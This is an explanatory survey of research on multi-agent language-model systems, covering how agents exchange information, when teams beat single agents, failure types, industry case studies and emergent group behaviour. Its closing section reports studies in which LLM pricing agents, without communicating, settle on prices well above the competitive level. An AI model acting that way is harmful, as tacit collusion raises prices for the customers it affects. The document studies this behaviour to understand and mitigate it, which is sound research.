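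More communication can be nearly useless even when every message is accurate. In *Allocation of Resources in Large Teams*, Arrow and Radner (1979) studied a team in which a resource manager with full information divides resources among many production processes, each run by a manager who sees only local conditions. They found that if the team is large and conditions vary independently from process to process, giving every manager full information adds approximately nothing to average output. A lead agent that divides up unrelated jobs is in a similar position, so its sub-agents probably have little to gain from reading each other's notes. Sub-agents repairing one large program probably have more to gain, because a change to one part can break another.

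People are not very good at judging how much information is worth collecting. In an experiment reported in *Descriptive Aspects of Team Theory*, 10% of the subjects recommended the best arrangement. Others collected too little information, or paid for information that didn't improve the result enough to cover its cost.

The rule also assumes that the agents share a common payoff. That fits test case (b), where one company runs all the agents, but not test case (c). There, the supplier's lowest acceptable price would be very useful to the purchasing agent, but the sales agent has good reason to withhold it.

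The order of messages affects how much agents have to send. In another of Chu and Shen's tasks, one agent has a manual with a yes-or-no entry for each of up to 64 error codes, and another has the code that came up. If the agent with the manual has to speak first, it must send all 64 entries, or 64 bits, to be sure of including the right one. If the other agent first sends the code, which takes six bits, the reply takes one. With a limit of 64 tokens on the messages, Qwen3.5-27B answered all 100 cases correctly when the agent with the code spoke first, and 74 when the agent with the manual sent as many entries as fit. A search service, as in test case (a), also relies on the model sending its query first, because nobody could send the model the whole index.

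Asking first stops being an advantage when the sender can fit the whole manual into a short enough message. Written in hexadecimal, the 64-entry manual fit within the limit, and sending it worked as well as asking. A manual with 1,024 entries fit into 256 tokens, but the model misread some of it and got 22 of 25 cases right. It got all 25 when the researchers let it reason for up to 32,768 tokens instead of 4,096, so a short message can require more reasoning from the receiver. Asking often failed with a smaller model, Gemma-4-E4B, which left the error code out of its question in 32 of 50 exchanges.

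### Text messages and shared files

Connected systems can exchange text, read and write shared state, or, in some recent experiments, pass on a model's internal states. *Silo-Bench* (Liu, Yang and colleagues, 2026) compared direct messages, broadcasts to the whole group and shared files on 30 computing tasks, with the data split among 2 to 100 agents. In one task, each agent has part of a list of numbers and must report the largest number in the whole list. The table gives the average share of agents that ended with the right answer.

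| Model | Direct messages | Broadcast | Shared files |
|---|---|---|---|
| DeepSeek-V3.1 | 38.9% | 40.4% | 31.5% |
| GPT-OSS-120B | 20.3% | 14.4% | 16.0% |
| Qwen3-Next-80B-A3B | 10.5% | 4.5% | 9.5% |

Liu and colleagues conclude that shared files usually do worse because agents reason poorly about shared state. DeepSeek's results fit that conclusion, but with the other two models, shared files did better than broadcasts and worse only than direct messages. The models date from 2025, and current ones would presumably score higher on all three channels.

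The logs show that in 37% of the runs examined, agents submitted an answer before they had heard from enough of the others. One agent in a group of 100 answered after contacting 28. In 29%, agents received all the data but computed the wrong result, such as 619 instead of 620. Some runs had both problems. Neither problem comes from a lack of channel capacity, so a faster channel would not necessarily fix them.

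### Passing on a model's internal states

When a language model reads text, each of its layers computes two lists of numbers for every token, a key and a value. The model uses the keys to find earlier content relevant to later tokens, and the values to retrieve it. The software stores both in a key-value cache so that the model doesn't have to process the whole text again for each new token. A model that writes a message has to reduce all this to words, one token at a time, and the receiver builds its own cache from those words.

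*Cache-to-Cache* (Fu, Min and colleagues, 2025) describes a way for one model to share information with another through their caches instead of through text. The two models, a sharer and a receiver, read the same question. At each connected layer, a small trained network combines the two caches and adds the result to the receiver's cache, and a gate determines which layers get the addition. The receiver then answers from the altered cache. Only the connecting networks need training, not the language models.

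With Qwen3-0.6B as the receiver and a Qwen2.5 model of similar size as the sharer, the results over four multiple-choice tests were:

- The receiver alone averaged 37.0%.
- With a written analysis from the sharer, it averaged 42.6%.
- With the combined caches, it averaged 48.0%.

On one of the tests, the whole exchange took 1.6 seconds with an 80-token written analysis and 0.45 seconds with combined caches, which needed no written message. With two other sharers, combined caches scored 4.2 and 3.1 points higher than text.

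Most of the improvement over the receiver alone seems to come from the trained connection and the extra pass through the question. When Fu and colleagues used a second copy of the receiver as the sharer, the average was still 46.4%, so using a different model seems to add only about 1.5 points. The method is faster than text regardless, but the accuracy figures are weaker evidence that communication helps than they first appear.

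*Latent Collaboration in Multi-Agent Systems* (Zou, Qiu and colleagues, 2025) describes LatentMAS, a system whose agents don't write out their reasoning either. At each step, a matrix converts the model's final-layer state to the form the first layer takes as input, and the result becomes the next input. After up to 80 such steps, the agent passes its whole cache to the next agent, which puts it in front of its own. Only the last agent writes text. The method requires no training.

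The paper's most prominent figure, an accuracy gain of up to 14.6%, is relative to a single model. Compared with teams of the same design that exchange text, the average gain is 2.8% for agents working in sequence and 4.6% for specialists who report to a summarizer. The efficiency gains are larger, with the system running about four times as fast and producing 71% to 84% fewer output tokens. On a set of 30 competition mathematics problems, a sequential team of Qwen3-8B agents scored 53.3% with text and 56.7% without it, a difference equivalent to one problem. Output fell from 38,596 tokens to 8,953.

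More recently, researchers have tried to make such transfers easier between different models. *Think Before You Speak* (2026) presents CacheFuse, which needs no trained network. Two models of different sizes read the same prompt, and CacheFuse blends their caches in a fixed proportion. This works only if the caches have the same dimensions.

Ordinary APIs don't allow any of this. Anthropic's Messages API, for example, doesn't let customers read out the model's cache or insert another one. Training the connecting networks in *Cache-to-Cache* requires the receiver's weights, the numbers that define the model, and LatentMAS requires the matrices that turn words into internal states and back. In practice, the operator has to run open-weight models on machines it controls. The company in test case (b) could do that for all its agents, but the two companies in test case (c) would have to open up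 their agents to each other, which A2A lets them avoid. People also can't read a cache the way they read a transcript, although Zou and colleagues include a debugging mode that converts the internal states to text.

In *Cache-to-Cache* and CacheFuse, both models read the same prompt, and in LatentMAS all the agents work on the same question. These results show that one model's processing can help another, but they don't show that agents with different facts will share and combine them.

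### Do agents pool what they know?

A group's distributed knowledge is what an imaginary agent would know if it saw everything the members see. *Systematic Failures in Collective Reasoning under Distributed Information in Multi-Agent LLMs* (Li, Naito and Shirado, 2025) measures how far groups of language models fall short of that agent. Its test, HiddenBench, has 65 tasks in a format social psychologists call the hidden profile. The facts that all members share point to a wrong answer. Each member also has private facts, which reveal the right answer only when combined.

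In one task, four village leaders must choose where to evacuate. They all know that West City has hotels ready across a bridge, that East Town offers shelter through a tunnel, and that a mudslide has blocked the walking trails to North Hill. One leader also knows that the river is just below the bridge, and another that a dam upstream is about to release water. A third knows that a supply truck was heading for the tunnel, and the fourth that a fire has blocked the truck. Together, these facts rule out the bridge and the tunnel, which leaves North Hill, reached by car.

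GPT-4.1 generated most of the tasks. Li and colleagues kept a generated task only if GPT-4.1 agents chose correctly at least 80% of the time with all the facts and at most 20% of the time with only their own share of them. Across 15 models, groups averaged 30.1% accuracy after discussion, while single agents with all the facts averaged 80.7%. The best model, Gemini-2.5-Pro, reached 67.1% in groups and 98.1% with all the facts. Human groups also had trouble on the three tasks they were given, going from 12.5% before discussion to 38.5% after it, compared with 60.4% for people who had all the facts.

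The agents failed mainly because they did not share what they knew, since they could use the facts once they had them. When the researchers made every agent disclose everything in the first round, GPT-4.1's score rose from 3.7% to 92.6% on a sample of 18 tasks, and Gemini-2.5-Flash's rose from 17.3% to 98.2%.

The set-up may explain some of the low accuracy. Nobody told the agents that their information differed, and their instructions limited each message to one or two sentences. But in a smaller trial with GPT-4.1, telling the agents about the difference raised accuracy only to 36.7%, and asking them to share everything raised it to 46.7%. A more structured discussion worked better. In two rounds, each agent shared one or two relevant facts and gave a reason why the leading option might be wrong, and then each summarized the evidence and voted. This raised GPT-4.1's accuracy on the 18 tasks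 from 3.7% to 80.0%, so short messages can't be the main obstacle.

Li and colleagues also report that failures get worse as groups grow, but the evidence for this is weaker. Discussion added 35 points in groups of three and less than one point in groups of seven. However, groups of six gained more than groups of five, and each of the larger sizes was tested on only five tasks.

More recent models have the same problem. Imel, Charradi and colleagues (2026), in *Rare, Relevant, and Still Wrong*, ran the HiddenBench discussions with DeepSeek-V4.1-Flash, with reasoning off. The groups voted correctly 24.6% of the time, although the same model was right 89.7% of the time when it had every fact. Only 1.7% of the private facts appeared in full in any message. The researchers searched for matching text, so this figure misses paraphrases, but the discussions clearly lacked evidence. A separate copy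 of the model that read the full transcript chose correctly 25.6% of the time, compared with 35.9% for one that got no notes. Reading the discussion made the decision worse, presumably because it mostly repeated the misleading shared facts. None of these tests included the strongest models of late 2026, which may do better.

A deciding model can give facts the wrong weight even when it receives all of them. Imel and colleagues built a second set of tasks in which they could vary which agents held which facts, and gave the deciding model a complete list of the facts, with labels showing which agents had stated each one. When the shared facts were misleading, DeepSeek-V4.1-Flash chose correctly 72.8% of the time with the labels and 97.2% without them. The model gave extra weight to facts labeled with all four agents, although all four had those facts only because the researchers had given them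 to everyone. But when the widely held facts were the useful ones, removing the labels made another model, Qwen2.5-7B, less accurate.

Groups of agents do better on some tasks where they can combine numbers instead of facts. InfoDelphi, the forecasting system in *Diverse Evidence, Better Forecasts* (2026), gives each agent a partly different selection of the evidence, has the agents exchange their reasons, and averages their final forecasts. Its Brier score, the average squared error of the forecast probabilities, was 0.165. The error rose to 0.170 without the discussion, and to 0.182 when the agents discussed identical evidence. Varying the evidence therefore reduced the error about three times as much as discussion did. Forecasting thus seems closer to the three instruments than to the coin tosses, since an average of separate estimates already captures most of what the agents know.

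## When does a team of AI systems beat a single one?

A team of agents usually uses more computing than one agent, so a better result may only show that more computing helps. Fan, Liu and colleagues (2026), in *Towards a Science of Collective AI*, propose a measure that allows for this, which they call collaboration gain:

Γ = (performance of the team) ÷ (best performance of a single agent with the same total resources)

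If Γ is above 1, working together helped. If it is 1 or less, the team's owner could have given the whole budget to one agent and done at least as well. The word "best" makes the test strict, because a single model can also use a large budget by answering the same question many times and keeping the most common answer.

A team can do better than a single system because its members can work at the same time and have separate contexts. Together they can read more than one context window holds, and the record of one job doesn't clutter another. Each member can specialize, with its own instructions and tools, and one can check another's work without having made the same assumptions. But coordination takes tokens and time. When an agent leaves information out of a message, the others don't get it, as happened in the HiddenBench discussions, and an agent that builds on another's mistake can make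 it worse.

### Ten steps and five votes

Suppose a job takes ten successive steps, each of which goes right 95% of the time, and any mistake ruins the result. If the mistakes are independent, the whole job succeeds with probability 0.95¹⁰, or about 60%. For 95% of jobs to succeed, each step would have to go right about 99.5% of the time.

If a job requires ten steps and each independently succeeds 95% of the time, the job succeeds about 60% of the time, whether one agent takes all ten steps or ten agents take one each. A team changes this result only if it changes the reliability of the steps. Handing work over may lower reliability, because the next agent knows less about what came before, while checking the work may raise it. If a second agent catches and repairs half the mistakes at each step, reliability per step rises to 97.5%, and the job succeeds about 78% of the time.

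Voting is another way to use several agents. Suppose five agents answer a yes-or-no question, each is right 70% of the time, and their errors are independent. The majority is right if at least three of them are, which has probability

10(0.7³)(0.3²) + 5(0.7⁴)(0.3) + 0.7⁵ ≈ 0.84.

If the five agents' errors coincide completely, they always give the same answer, so the majority is right only 70% of the time and the owner gains nothing by paying for more than one. If they give the same answer on half the questions and answer independently on the rest, the majority is right about 77% of the time. Voting can also reduce accuracy. If five independent agents are each right only 40% of the time, the majority is right about 32% of the time.

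### How often models make the same mistake

*Correlated Errors in Large Language Models* (Kim, Garg and colleagues, 2025) measured how much models' errors overlap, using the answers of 71 models to 14,042 multiple-choice questions with four options. When two models both got a question wrong, they chose the same wrong option about 60% of the time, compared with a third if each had picked a wrong option at random. On a second leaderboard, with 349 models and mostly ten options per question, the figure was 42%, compared with 13% by chance.

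Mistakes overlapped more among models from the same company and among models built on the same base architecture. They also overlapped more among more accurate models, even when those came from different companies. Using several of the best models therefore protects less against shared mistakes than the number of suppliers would suggest.

The 60% can't be used directly in the voting formula, because it is measured only on questions that both models got wrong, not on how often both are wrong. Some of the agreement may also come from questions with an especially tempting wrong option. Still, agreement on wrong answers weakens votes with more than two possible answers, which work best when the agents that are wrong split their votes among different answers. It also weakens checking. When Kim, Garg and colleagues used one model to grade others, it overrated models less accurate than itself, because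 it marked the mistakes it shared with them as correct.

Overlap also matters among agents with different owners. In a simulated labor market, 20 firms each picked a model at random to rank applicants and interviewed the top quarter. About 20% of applicants got no interview from any firm. If the firms had ranked people at random, the figure would have been 0.3%.

### Five arrangements on six kinds of task

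The most systematic comparison of teams with single agents comes from Kim, Gu and colleagues (2025), in *Towards a Science of Scaling Agent Systems*, who tested 260 combinations of model, task and arrangement. They used nine models from OpenAI, Google and Anthropic, the strongest of which was GPT-5, in five arrangements:

- **Single:** one agent works for up to ten rounds.
- **Independent:** three agents work alone, and the software joins their answers together without comparing them.
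- **Centralized:** a lead agent directs three sub-agents, for up to five rounds.
- **Decentralized:** three agents debate for three rounds and settle on an answer.
- **Hybrid:** a lead agent directs the others, which can also send each other some messages.

The independent team is not the team of five voters, because nobody counts votes. Its poor results therefore say little about voting.

All the arrangements had the same tools, task prompts, and reasoning budget, which averaged 4,800 tokens per attempt. Messages between agents seem to have used additional tokens, so the comparison somewhat favors teams. Centralized teams succeeded almost exactly as often as single agents overall, but had less than a third as many successes per thousand tokens.

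The table gives average success rates for three of the arrangements.

| Task | Single | Independent | Centralized |
|---|---|---|---|
| Financial analysis (Finance Agent) | 34.9% | about 55% | 63.1% |
| Finding information on the web (BrowseComp-Plus) | 31.8% | about 21% | 31.9% |
| Office work with 16 tools (WorkBench) | 62.9% | about 56% | 62.1% |
| Repairing software (SWE-bench Verified) | 52.2% | 44.4% | 50.6% |
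| Command-line jobs (Terminal-Bench) | 34.4% | 35.0% | 27.8% |
| Crafting objects in Minecraft (PlanCraft) | 56.8% | 17.0% | 28.2% |

Centralized teams had the largest gain over a single agent, 80.8% on financial analysis, and independent teams had the largest loss, 70% on PlanCraft. Decentralized teams scored highest on web search (34.7%) and office work (66.4%). Averaged over all tasks and team types, using a team changed performance by −0.3%, so whether teams help depends almost entirely on the task.

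The logs show why. To assess a merger, one sub-agent could read news and regulatory coverage, another could read the companies' official filings, and a third could estimate the effect on operations. None had to wait for another, and the lead agent combined what they found. In PlanCraft, a single agent that had to make a diorite wall looked up the recipe, put six pieces of diorite in the grid and crafted the wall. A centralized team assigned one agent to research the recipe, another to check the inventory and a third to craft the wall. The first two jobs didn't need separate agents, because looking up a recipe takes one step and every agent could already see the inventory.

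Kim, Gu and colleagues also report that independent teams amplified errors 17.2 times, compared with 7.8 times for decentralized, 5.1 for hybrid and 4.4 for centralized teams. These figures estimate, from the tokens in the logs, how much extra work coordination failures caused, not how many more wrong answers the teams gave. Independent teams failed at 63% of tasks on average and single agents at 53%, a ratio of about 1.2. In the researchers' statistical model, error amplification by itself had no significant effect on success.

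The breakdown by type of error is easier to interpret. Teams with a lead agent overlooked information established earlier 8% of the time, compared with 16% to 25% for single agents. Coordination failures, such as misread messages and conflicting assignments, occurred 12% of the time in hybrid teams and 2% in centralized ones. Supervision seems to help, but letting supervised agents also message each other directly leads to more coordination failures.

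### Is there a 45% rule?

The study's best-known conclusion is that adding agents stops helping once a single agent succeeds at about 45% of tasks. This is plausible, since a task that one agent does well leaves little room for improvement and coordination still adds overhead, but the evidence is weaker than the paper suggests. The model's term for this effect is no longer statistically significant (p = 0.105) once the analysis accounts for correlation between results on the same benchmark. The term that remains significant, which the researchers cite as confirmation, mainly shows that tasks that are easy for one agent are also easy for teams. Office work is also an exception, because decentralized teams improved on a single agent that already succeeded 63% of the time.

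The predictive model identified the best arrangement in 87% of held-out cases, compared with 20% for guessing. But those cases came from the same benchmarks used to fit it. For three newer AI models on web search, it predicted that the hybrid team would do best, but each time a centralized or decentralized team did.

The study's budget of a few thousand tokens per attempt also limits its conclusions. A single agent's context never fills up at that size, so the study could hardly detect one of the main advantages of a team. The small budget also makes large teams look impractical, because the number of turns grew with roughly the 1.7th power of the number of agents, from 7 for one agent to a predicted 157 for ten. With 4,800 tokens to share, ten agents would have about 30 tokens per turn. This is a good reason not to split a small job among ten agents, but we can infer little from it about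 jobs with budgets of millions of tokens.

Other work on team size has the same difficulty. *When the Mythical Man-Month Meets Agentic Web Systems* (2026) finds that teams building web applications used the fewest tokens per agent with about eight agents. But total use kept rising as teams grew, so a team of eight may not be the cheapest, and it may not produce the best software either.

### What goes wrong inside a team

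Cemri and Pan (2025), in *Why Do Multi-Agent LLM Systems Fail?*, studied systems that failed at between 41% and 86.7% of their tasks. Experts read records of the runs and sorted the problems into 14 types, which fall into three categories. A language model then used these types to label more records, bringing the total to 1,642.

| Category | Share of failures | Most common types |
|---|---|---|
| System design | 44% | Repeating a step (16%), not recognizing when to stop (12%), disobeying the task description (12%) |
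| Misalignment between agents | 32% | Acting against one's own reasoning (13%), drifting off the task (7%), not asking for clarification (7%) |
| Checking the result | 24% | Checking wrongly (9%), checking incompletely or not at all (8%), stopping too early (6%) |

Not all of these failures should be attributed to teamwork. A single agent can also repeat a step or ignore its instructions, and the most common type in the second category is a mismatch between one agent's reasoning and its action. Without matching runs by single agents, nobody can tell how many of these failures a single agent would have avoided.

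Less than 1% of the failures involved an agent withholding information, although that was the main problem in HiddenBench. The difference probably comes partly from the tasks, since agents on a software project rarely start with private facts that the others need. A missing message is also harder to notice in a log than a bad one.

*Coordination as an Architectural Layer for LLM-Based Multi-Agent Systems* (2026) describes two forecasting cases in which a step that looked like an independent check didn't work as one, and the team gave a bad answer. In one, the agents criticized each other's forecasts, and the pressure to agree eliminated a correct minority view. In the other, agents worked in sequence, and the later ones gave a confident probability without checking whether the earlier ones had found any real evidence.

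Researchers have since moved from classifying failures to locating them. *Know the Shape, Find the Fault* (2026) describes methods that replay a run with one step changed, or deliberately insert a fault, to find which agent and step caused a failure. *Understanding Communication Failures in Multi-Agent LLM Systems* (2026) classifies failures in discussions that ended in a wrong answer. It leaves out successful discussions, so it can't show how often agents behave the same way and still get the answer right.

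### Anthropic and Cognition

In June 2025, two AI companies published apparently opposite advice one day apart. In *Don't Build Multi-Agents* (2025), published on June 12, Walden Yan, a co-founder of Cognition, which makes the programming agent Devin, argued against splitting work among agents. Yan gives the example of copying the mobile game Flappy Bird. A lead agent asks one sub-agent for a moving background with green pipes and another for a bird that the player can move up and down. The first misunderstands and builds a background in the style of Super Mario Bros. The second makes a bird that moves nothing like the original, and the lead agent has to combine the two.

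Giving both sub-agents the original request doesn't solve the problem, because neither can see what the other is doing. Each has to choose a visual style, for example, and the choices may clash even if both are reasonable. Yan concludes that agents should share their full records, not just messages, and that actions contain implicit decisions that can conflict. The simplest way to follow both principles is to use one agent. When its record gets too long, another model can condense it.

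Anthropic's *How we built our multi-agent research system*, published on June 13, describes a lead agent that plans a search, starts three to five sub-agents at once and combines their findings. Another agent then adds the citations. On the company's own research tasks, a team with Claude Opus 4 in the lead and Claude Sonnet 4 sub-agents did 90.2% better than Claude Opus 4 alone. The single agent failed to name all the board members of the information technology companies in the S&P 500, searching for them one after another, but the team divided up the companies and succeeded.

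The comparison didn't control for token use. Anthropic reports that agents typically use about 4 times as many tokens as a chat and teams about 15 times as many, so a team uses nearly four times as many as an agent. On a separate test of web research, token use alone explained 80% of the variation in performance. Much of the 90.2% may therefore come from using more tokens. The best argument for the team is that a single agent couldn't have used the extra tokens as well, because its context would have filled up and its searches would have taken too long. That may be right, but the comparison doesn't test it.

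The two companies disagreed less than the titles of their articles suggest. Anthropic warned that teams are poorly suited to most programming and to tasks where all agents need the same context. It also described early versions of its system that started 50 sub-agents for a simple question. Yan approved of how Anthropic's programming tool, Claude Code, used sub-agents at the time, mostly to answer questions and not to write code. Searching is easy to divide because agents can read different pages without spoiling each other's work, but writing is harder because everything they produce has to fit together.

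Yan still defended single agents that September, in the interview *Why Cognition does not use multi-agent systems* (jxnl.co, 2025). By April 2026 that had changed, and *Multi-Agents* (Yan, 2026) reports that Cognition now uses teams, provided that only one agent writes and the others advise. One adviser reviews Devin's code and finds an average of two bugs per proposed change, about 58% of them severe. It works best when it isn't given the record of how Devin wrote the code, because it then has to reason from the code itself and has a short context, in which models tend to make better decisions. Devin then decides which findings to act on, using the information it has about the user's wishes.

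This qualifies the lesson about correlated errors. Two copies of one model may share blind spots from training, but a copy with a fresh context does not share the assumptions that the other picked up during hours of work, so its check is partly independent. However, Cognition sells the product and gives no figure for the bugs that the reviewer misses.

Other arrangements worked less well. Cognition let a small, cheap model consult a stronger one, but the small model was poor at recognizing when it needed help, and the method worked better when both models were strong. A managing agent can now divide a larger job among several copies of Devin, but such managers tended to act as if the copies had the same information they did. Yan calls unstructured swarms of negotiating agents "mostly a distraction".

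### Sixteen agents and a compiler

Anthropic has since moved further toward teams that write. In *Building a C compiler with a team of parallel Claudes*, published on February 5, 2026, its researcher Nicholas Carlini described how 16 copies of Claude Opus 4.6 wrote a C compiler, a program that translates C code into instructions a processor can run. The work took two weeks and nearly 2,000 sessions, cost just under $20,000, and produced 100,000 lines of code that can compile a working Linux operating system kernel.

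The set-up resembled test case (b), in which agents repair a program in a shared folder, but it had no lead agent. Each agent worked in its own copy of the code and merged its changes into a shared copy. To claim a task, an agent wrote a small text file with the task's name into a shared folder. If two agents tried to claim the same task, the version-control software made the second choose another. The agents' only other way to exchange messages was to leave notes in the files about progress and failed approaches. Some agents had special roles, such as removing duplicate code or criticizing the design.

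Carlini put most of the effort into tests. While hundreds of separate tests were failing, each agent could take a different one. But compiling the Linux kernel was one large task, so all the agents ran into the same bug, fixed it and overwrote each other's fixes. At that point 16 agents were no more useful than one. Carlini solved this with a new test that compiled a random majority of the kernel's files with GCC, an established compiler, and the rest with the new compiler. If the kernel then failed, the fault had to involve the files compiled with the new compiler, and different agents could look for different bugs again.

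The experiment thus shows that parallel writers need tasks they can finish separately and a way to test whether each task is done. Yan similarly points out that such demonstrations have a simple, checkable definition of success, which most commercial software lacks. The compiler produced slower code than GCC does with all its optimizations switched off, relied on GCC for one stage of starting Linux on some processors, and often broke when new features were added. Chris Lattner, who has built several major compilers, judged it a "competent textbook implementation", according to Willison, in *The Claude C Compiler*.

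Carlini did not run a single agent with the same budget, so it is unknown how much the other 15 agents added beyond saving time. He did try earlier models on the project. Opus 4.5 could produce a working compiler, but not one that handled large programs, so the improvement in the model evidently mattered a great deal.

### Ten thousand agents and one proof

OpenAI used a far larger team on the Navier–Stokes problem, which asks whether the equations of fluid flow can break down, with speeds growing without limit, even if the motion starts smoothly. The team proved that the equations can break down when a smooth outside force acts on the fluid. According to OpenAI's *On the Navier–Stokes Millennium Prize Problem* (2026), the group that found the proof had on the order of 10,000 agents running at once and took about 88 hours. Axios' *OpenAI's historic math solution overshadowed by credit controversy*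 (2026) reports that company executives put the cost in the "millions of dollars".

People made the broadest divisions of the work, giving some groups of agents the versions of the problem that would show the equations always have smooth solutions, and other groups the versions that would show they sometimes don't. Agents could send messages only within their own group. A smaller team of nearly 100 agents solved a related problem about fluids without viscosity in about 50 hours. OpenAI then moved agents from other mathematical problems to Navier–Stokes and gave them that solution. Later, staff used Codex to collect the most useful ideas from each group and pass them to the others, including the winning group.

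OpenAI has not described how the agents divided the work within a group or how they checked each other's ideas. The agents sent 2.7 million messages and wrote about 130 billion tokens while solving the problem, or roughly 48,000 tokens per message. If about 10,000 agents did nearly all of the work, each sent around three messages an hour. These figures suggest that the agents spent most of their effort working separately, which would fit a search where many agents try different approaches and few of those approaches succeed.

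The final check is better documented. GPT-6 Astra took another 17 hours to translate the proof into Lean, a language in which a computer can verify every step. One wrong step can ruin a long proof, just as it can ruin the ten-step job, and a long proof has far more steps. Lean removes that risk for the finished proof, however many mistakes the agents made along the way.

OpenAI reports no attempt by a single agent with comparable resources. It also replaced the model with a further trained version during the run, so we can't tell how much of the team's progress came from having more agents and how much from a better model. A useful comparison would give one agent the same model, the solution to the related problem and the same 130 billion tokens. That agent would probably need far longer than 88 hours to use that many tokens.

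## What group behaviour appears that nobody designed?

OpenAI wanted a proof when it gave its 10,000 agents a mathematical problem, but connected systems can also produce patterns that nobody asked for. Group behavior is emergent if it forms a pattern at the level of the group that nobody instructed any member to produce. For example, a traffic jam forms as each driver reacts to the car in front, although no driver wants a jam.

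An emergent pattern is therefore not evidence that the agents share a goal. The sub-agents in test case (b) do share a goal, but their cooperation isn't emergent because a lead agent tells them what to do. Chopra (2025), in *What is a Multi-Agent System?*, complains that most products sold as multi-agent systems are workflows directed in this way, and reserves the term for systems whose coordination arises from the agents' interactions.

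Several other things can look like emergence. Agents may behave alike because they learned from the same text or are copies of one model. An experimenter may have indirectly asked for the pattern in the instructions. On a public site, a person may have told an agent what to post.

### Agreeing on a letter

*Emergent Social Conventions and Collective Bias in LLM Populations* (Ashery, Aiello and Baronchelli, 2024; published in *Science Advances* in 2025) tested whether agents can settle on a convention without anyone proposing one. It used the naming game, which researchers had earlier tried with people. A group consists of 24 copies of one language model. At each step, the software picks two at random, and each chooses a letter from a list of ten without seeing the other's choice. If the letters match, both gain 100 points, and if not, both lose 50. Each agent's prompt contains the choices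 and points from its last five games. The prompt describes a long game with a single partner, although the partner keeps changing, and doesn't mention a larger group.

In most early games, the partners pick different letters. But an agent that has just matched a partner nearly always repeats the letter, so a letter that becomes slightly more common produces more matches and spreads further. With three of the four models, the whole group was using one letter by about the fifteenth round. The oldest model, Llama-2-70b-Chat, took longer. Groups of 200 agents also settled on one letter.

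The instructions explain part of this, because they reward two agents for agreeing, but nobody told all 24 to agree. Agents in a much simpler mathematical version of the game, which only add words to a list and delete them, converge in much the same way. Those agents have no training data, so a convention can form without language models or shared training data.

### A preference that new agents don't show

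More surprisingly, when Llama-3.1-70B agents could choose only Q or M, all 40 groups settled on M. Yet agents with no memory chose M in 50.8% of 10,000 trials, which is statistically indistinguishable from chance.

All 40 groups of agents running on Llama-3-70B also settled on M, even though new agents chose it slightly less than half the time (48.7%). In the mathematical version, even a small bias toward one word is enough to make a whole group adopt it, so if these groups had amplified their agents' first choices, the result would have been the opposite.

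The bias comes from how agents respond to their past games. After a Llama-3.1 agent plays M while its partner plays Q, then plays Q while its partner plays M, it chooses M next 85% of the time. When the letters in that history are swapped, it chooses Q only 45% of the time, though an agent that treated the letters alike would choose Q 85% of the time. By the third game, such differences have raised the overall share of M to 56%, and from then on agents meet M more often in successful games.

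Each agent has the group's bias, but shows it only after certain histories of play, so a safety test on new agents would miss it. Testing agents after one game would not help much either, because at that point they lean slightly toward Q, if anything. Testers need to know which histories the agents will actually have, and that depends on the group.

The evidence is weaker for Claude 3.5 Sonnet, whose groups split 26 to 14. A split at least that uneven would happen by chance about 8% of the time.

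Ashery and colleagues ruled out several simpler causes. They shuffled the order of the letters in every prompt, tried two other prompts, and replaced the letters with random strings, and groups still developed preferences. A version of Llama-3.1 without the later training that turns a model into a chatbot also developed one. They didn't test groups of different models. Copies of one model share quirks, which add up, but the quirks of different models might partly cancel out.

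### How many dissenters it takes

Ashery and colleagues then started groups with a settled convention and added agents that always used the other letter. The table gives the smallest number of these agents that made the rest switch.

| Model | Group size | To overturn the favored letter | To overturn the other letter |
|---|---|---|---|
| Llama-3-70B | 48 | 6 (13%) | 1 (2%) |
| Llama-3.1-70B | 24 | 10 (42%) | 0 |
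| Claude 3.5 Sonnet | 24 | 5 (21%) | 5 (21%) |
| Llama-2-70b-Chat | 24 | 16 (67%) | 11 (46%) |

The zero means that the group abandoned the less favored letter without any dissenters. Claude groups needed the same number of dissenters for both letters, which is consistent with Claude's weaker preference. A similar experiment with people found a threshold of about 25%, but these figures suggest that no single percentage applies to language models. The figures are rough because the Llama-3 groups had shorter memories and only three runs per condition, and for the other models a switch counted only if it happened within 30 rounds.

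### A market that rewards speed

Agents in the naming game have the same interests, but buyers and sellers in a market don't. *Magentic Marketplace* (Bansal, Hua and colleagues at Microsoft, 2025) simulates a market with up to 100 agents buying for customers and 300 selling for businesses such as Mexican restaurants. Each buying agent is told to meet all of its customer's requirements at the lowest price. It searches for sellers, asks about details such as parking, receives offers and pays for one.

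When the search returned the three best matches, the strongest models came close to the best possible result for customers. With an ordinary search, increasing the number of results from 3 to 100 reduced customers' total benefit by 4% with GPT-4o, by 44% with GPT-5 on minimal reasoning, and by 65% with Claude Sonnet 4.

Buyers also tended to take the first offer they received. They chose it between 60% and 100% of the time, depending on the model, and hardly ever chose the third. Bansal and colleagues estimate that answering first gave a seller a 10- to 30-fold advantage.

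The buyers favored speed without being told to, but this is a bias of each buyer rather than emergent group behavior, since one buyer with three offers would show it too. Group behavior would emerge if sellers responded to the bias by racing to answer first, neglecting price and quality. Bansal and colleagues predict such a race, but it couldn't happen in their simulation because the sellers didn't learn from earlier sales. Using a mixture of models probably wouldn't prevent the race, since every model they tested had the bias.

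### High prices without an agreement

Economists have long worried that sellers' pricing software could learn to collude. *Mitigating Emergent Collusion in LLM Pricing Agents* (2026) defines autonomous algorithmic collusion as algorithms reaching prices above the competitive level without anyone designing them to collude. In 2020, Calvano and colleagues showed that simple learning programs could do this in a simulated market. Some evidence also comes from real markets. *Who Leads and Who Collects* (Lee, 2026) reports that margins at German gas stations rose after both stations in a local pair adopted pricing software, but not when only one did.

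*Algorithmic Collusion by Large Language Models*, by Fish and colleagues (2024), extended this research to language models. GPT-4 agents set prices for two competing firms over 300 periods. They were told to maximize long-run profit and could not message each other, yet they soon reached prices above the competitive level. Innocuous changes to the prompt affected how high the prices went, and the agents often expressed concern about price wars in their written plans. But both firms used the same model, so the result might have depended on each agent competing against a copy of itself.

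Lee tested this in October 2026 with four sellers and inexpensive models from four companies. The sellers see each other's past prices but can't communicate. Each unit costs 1.00 to make, the competitive price is 1.33, and a monopolist that owned all four firms would charge 2.05. If all four charge 2.05, each earns 0.20 per period. A seller that cuts its price to 1.50 earns 0.34 and leaves the others with 0.08, so undercutting is tempting. Lee measures collusion as

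(average profit − competitive profit) ÷ (monopoly profit − competitive profit),

which is 0 under competition and 1 under monopoly. The table shows some of the results, each averaged over 20 runs.

| Sellers | Collusion index | Average price |
|---|---|---|
| Four Claude | 0.79 | 1.91 |
| Four Gemini | 0.72 | 2.29 |
| Four DeepSeek | 0.24 | 1.51 |
| Four GPT | −0.15 | 2.62 |
| Two Gemini, two Claude | 0.92 | 2.08 |
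| Two Claude, two DeepSeek | 0.33 | 1.56 |
| One of each | 0.02 | 1.41 |

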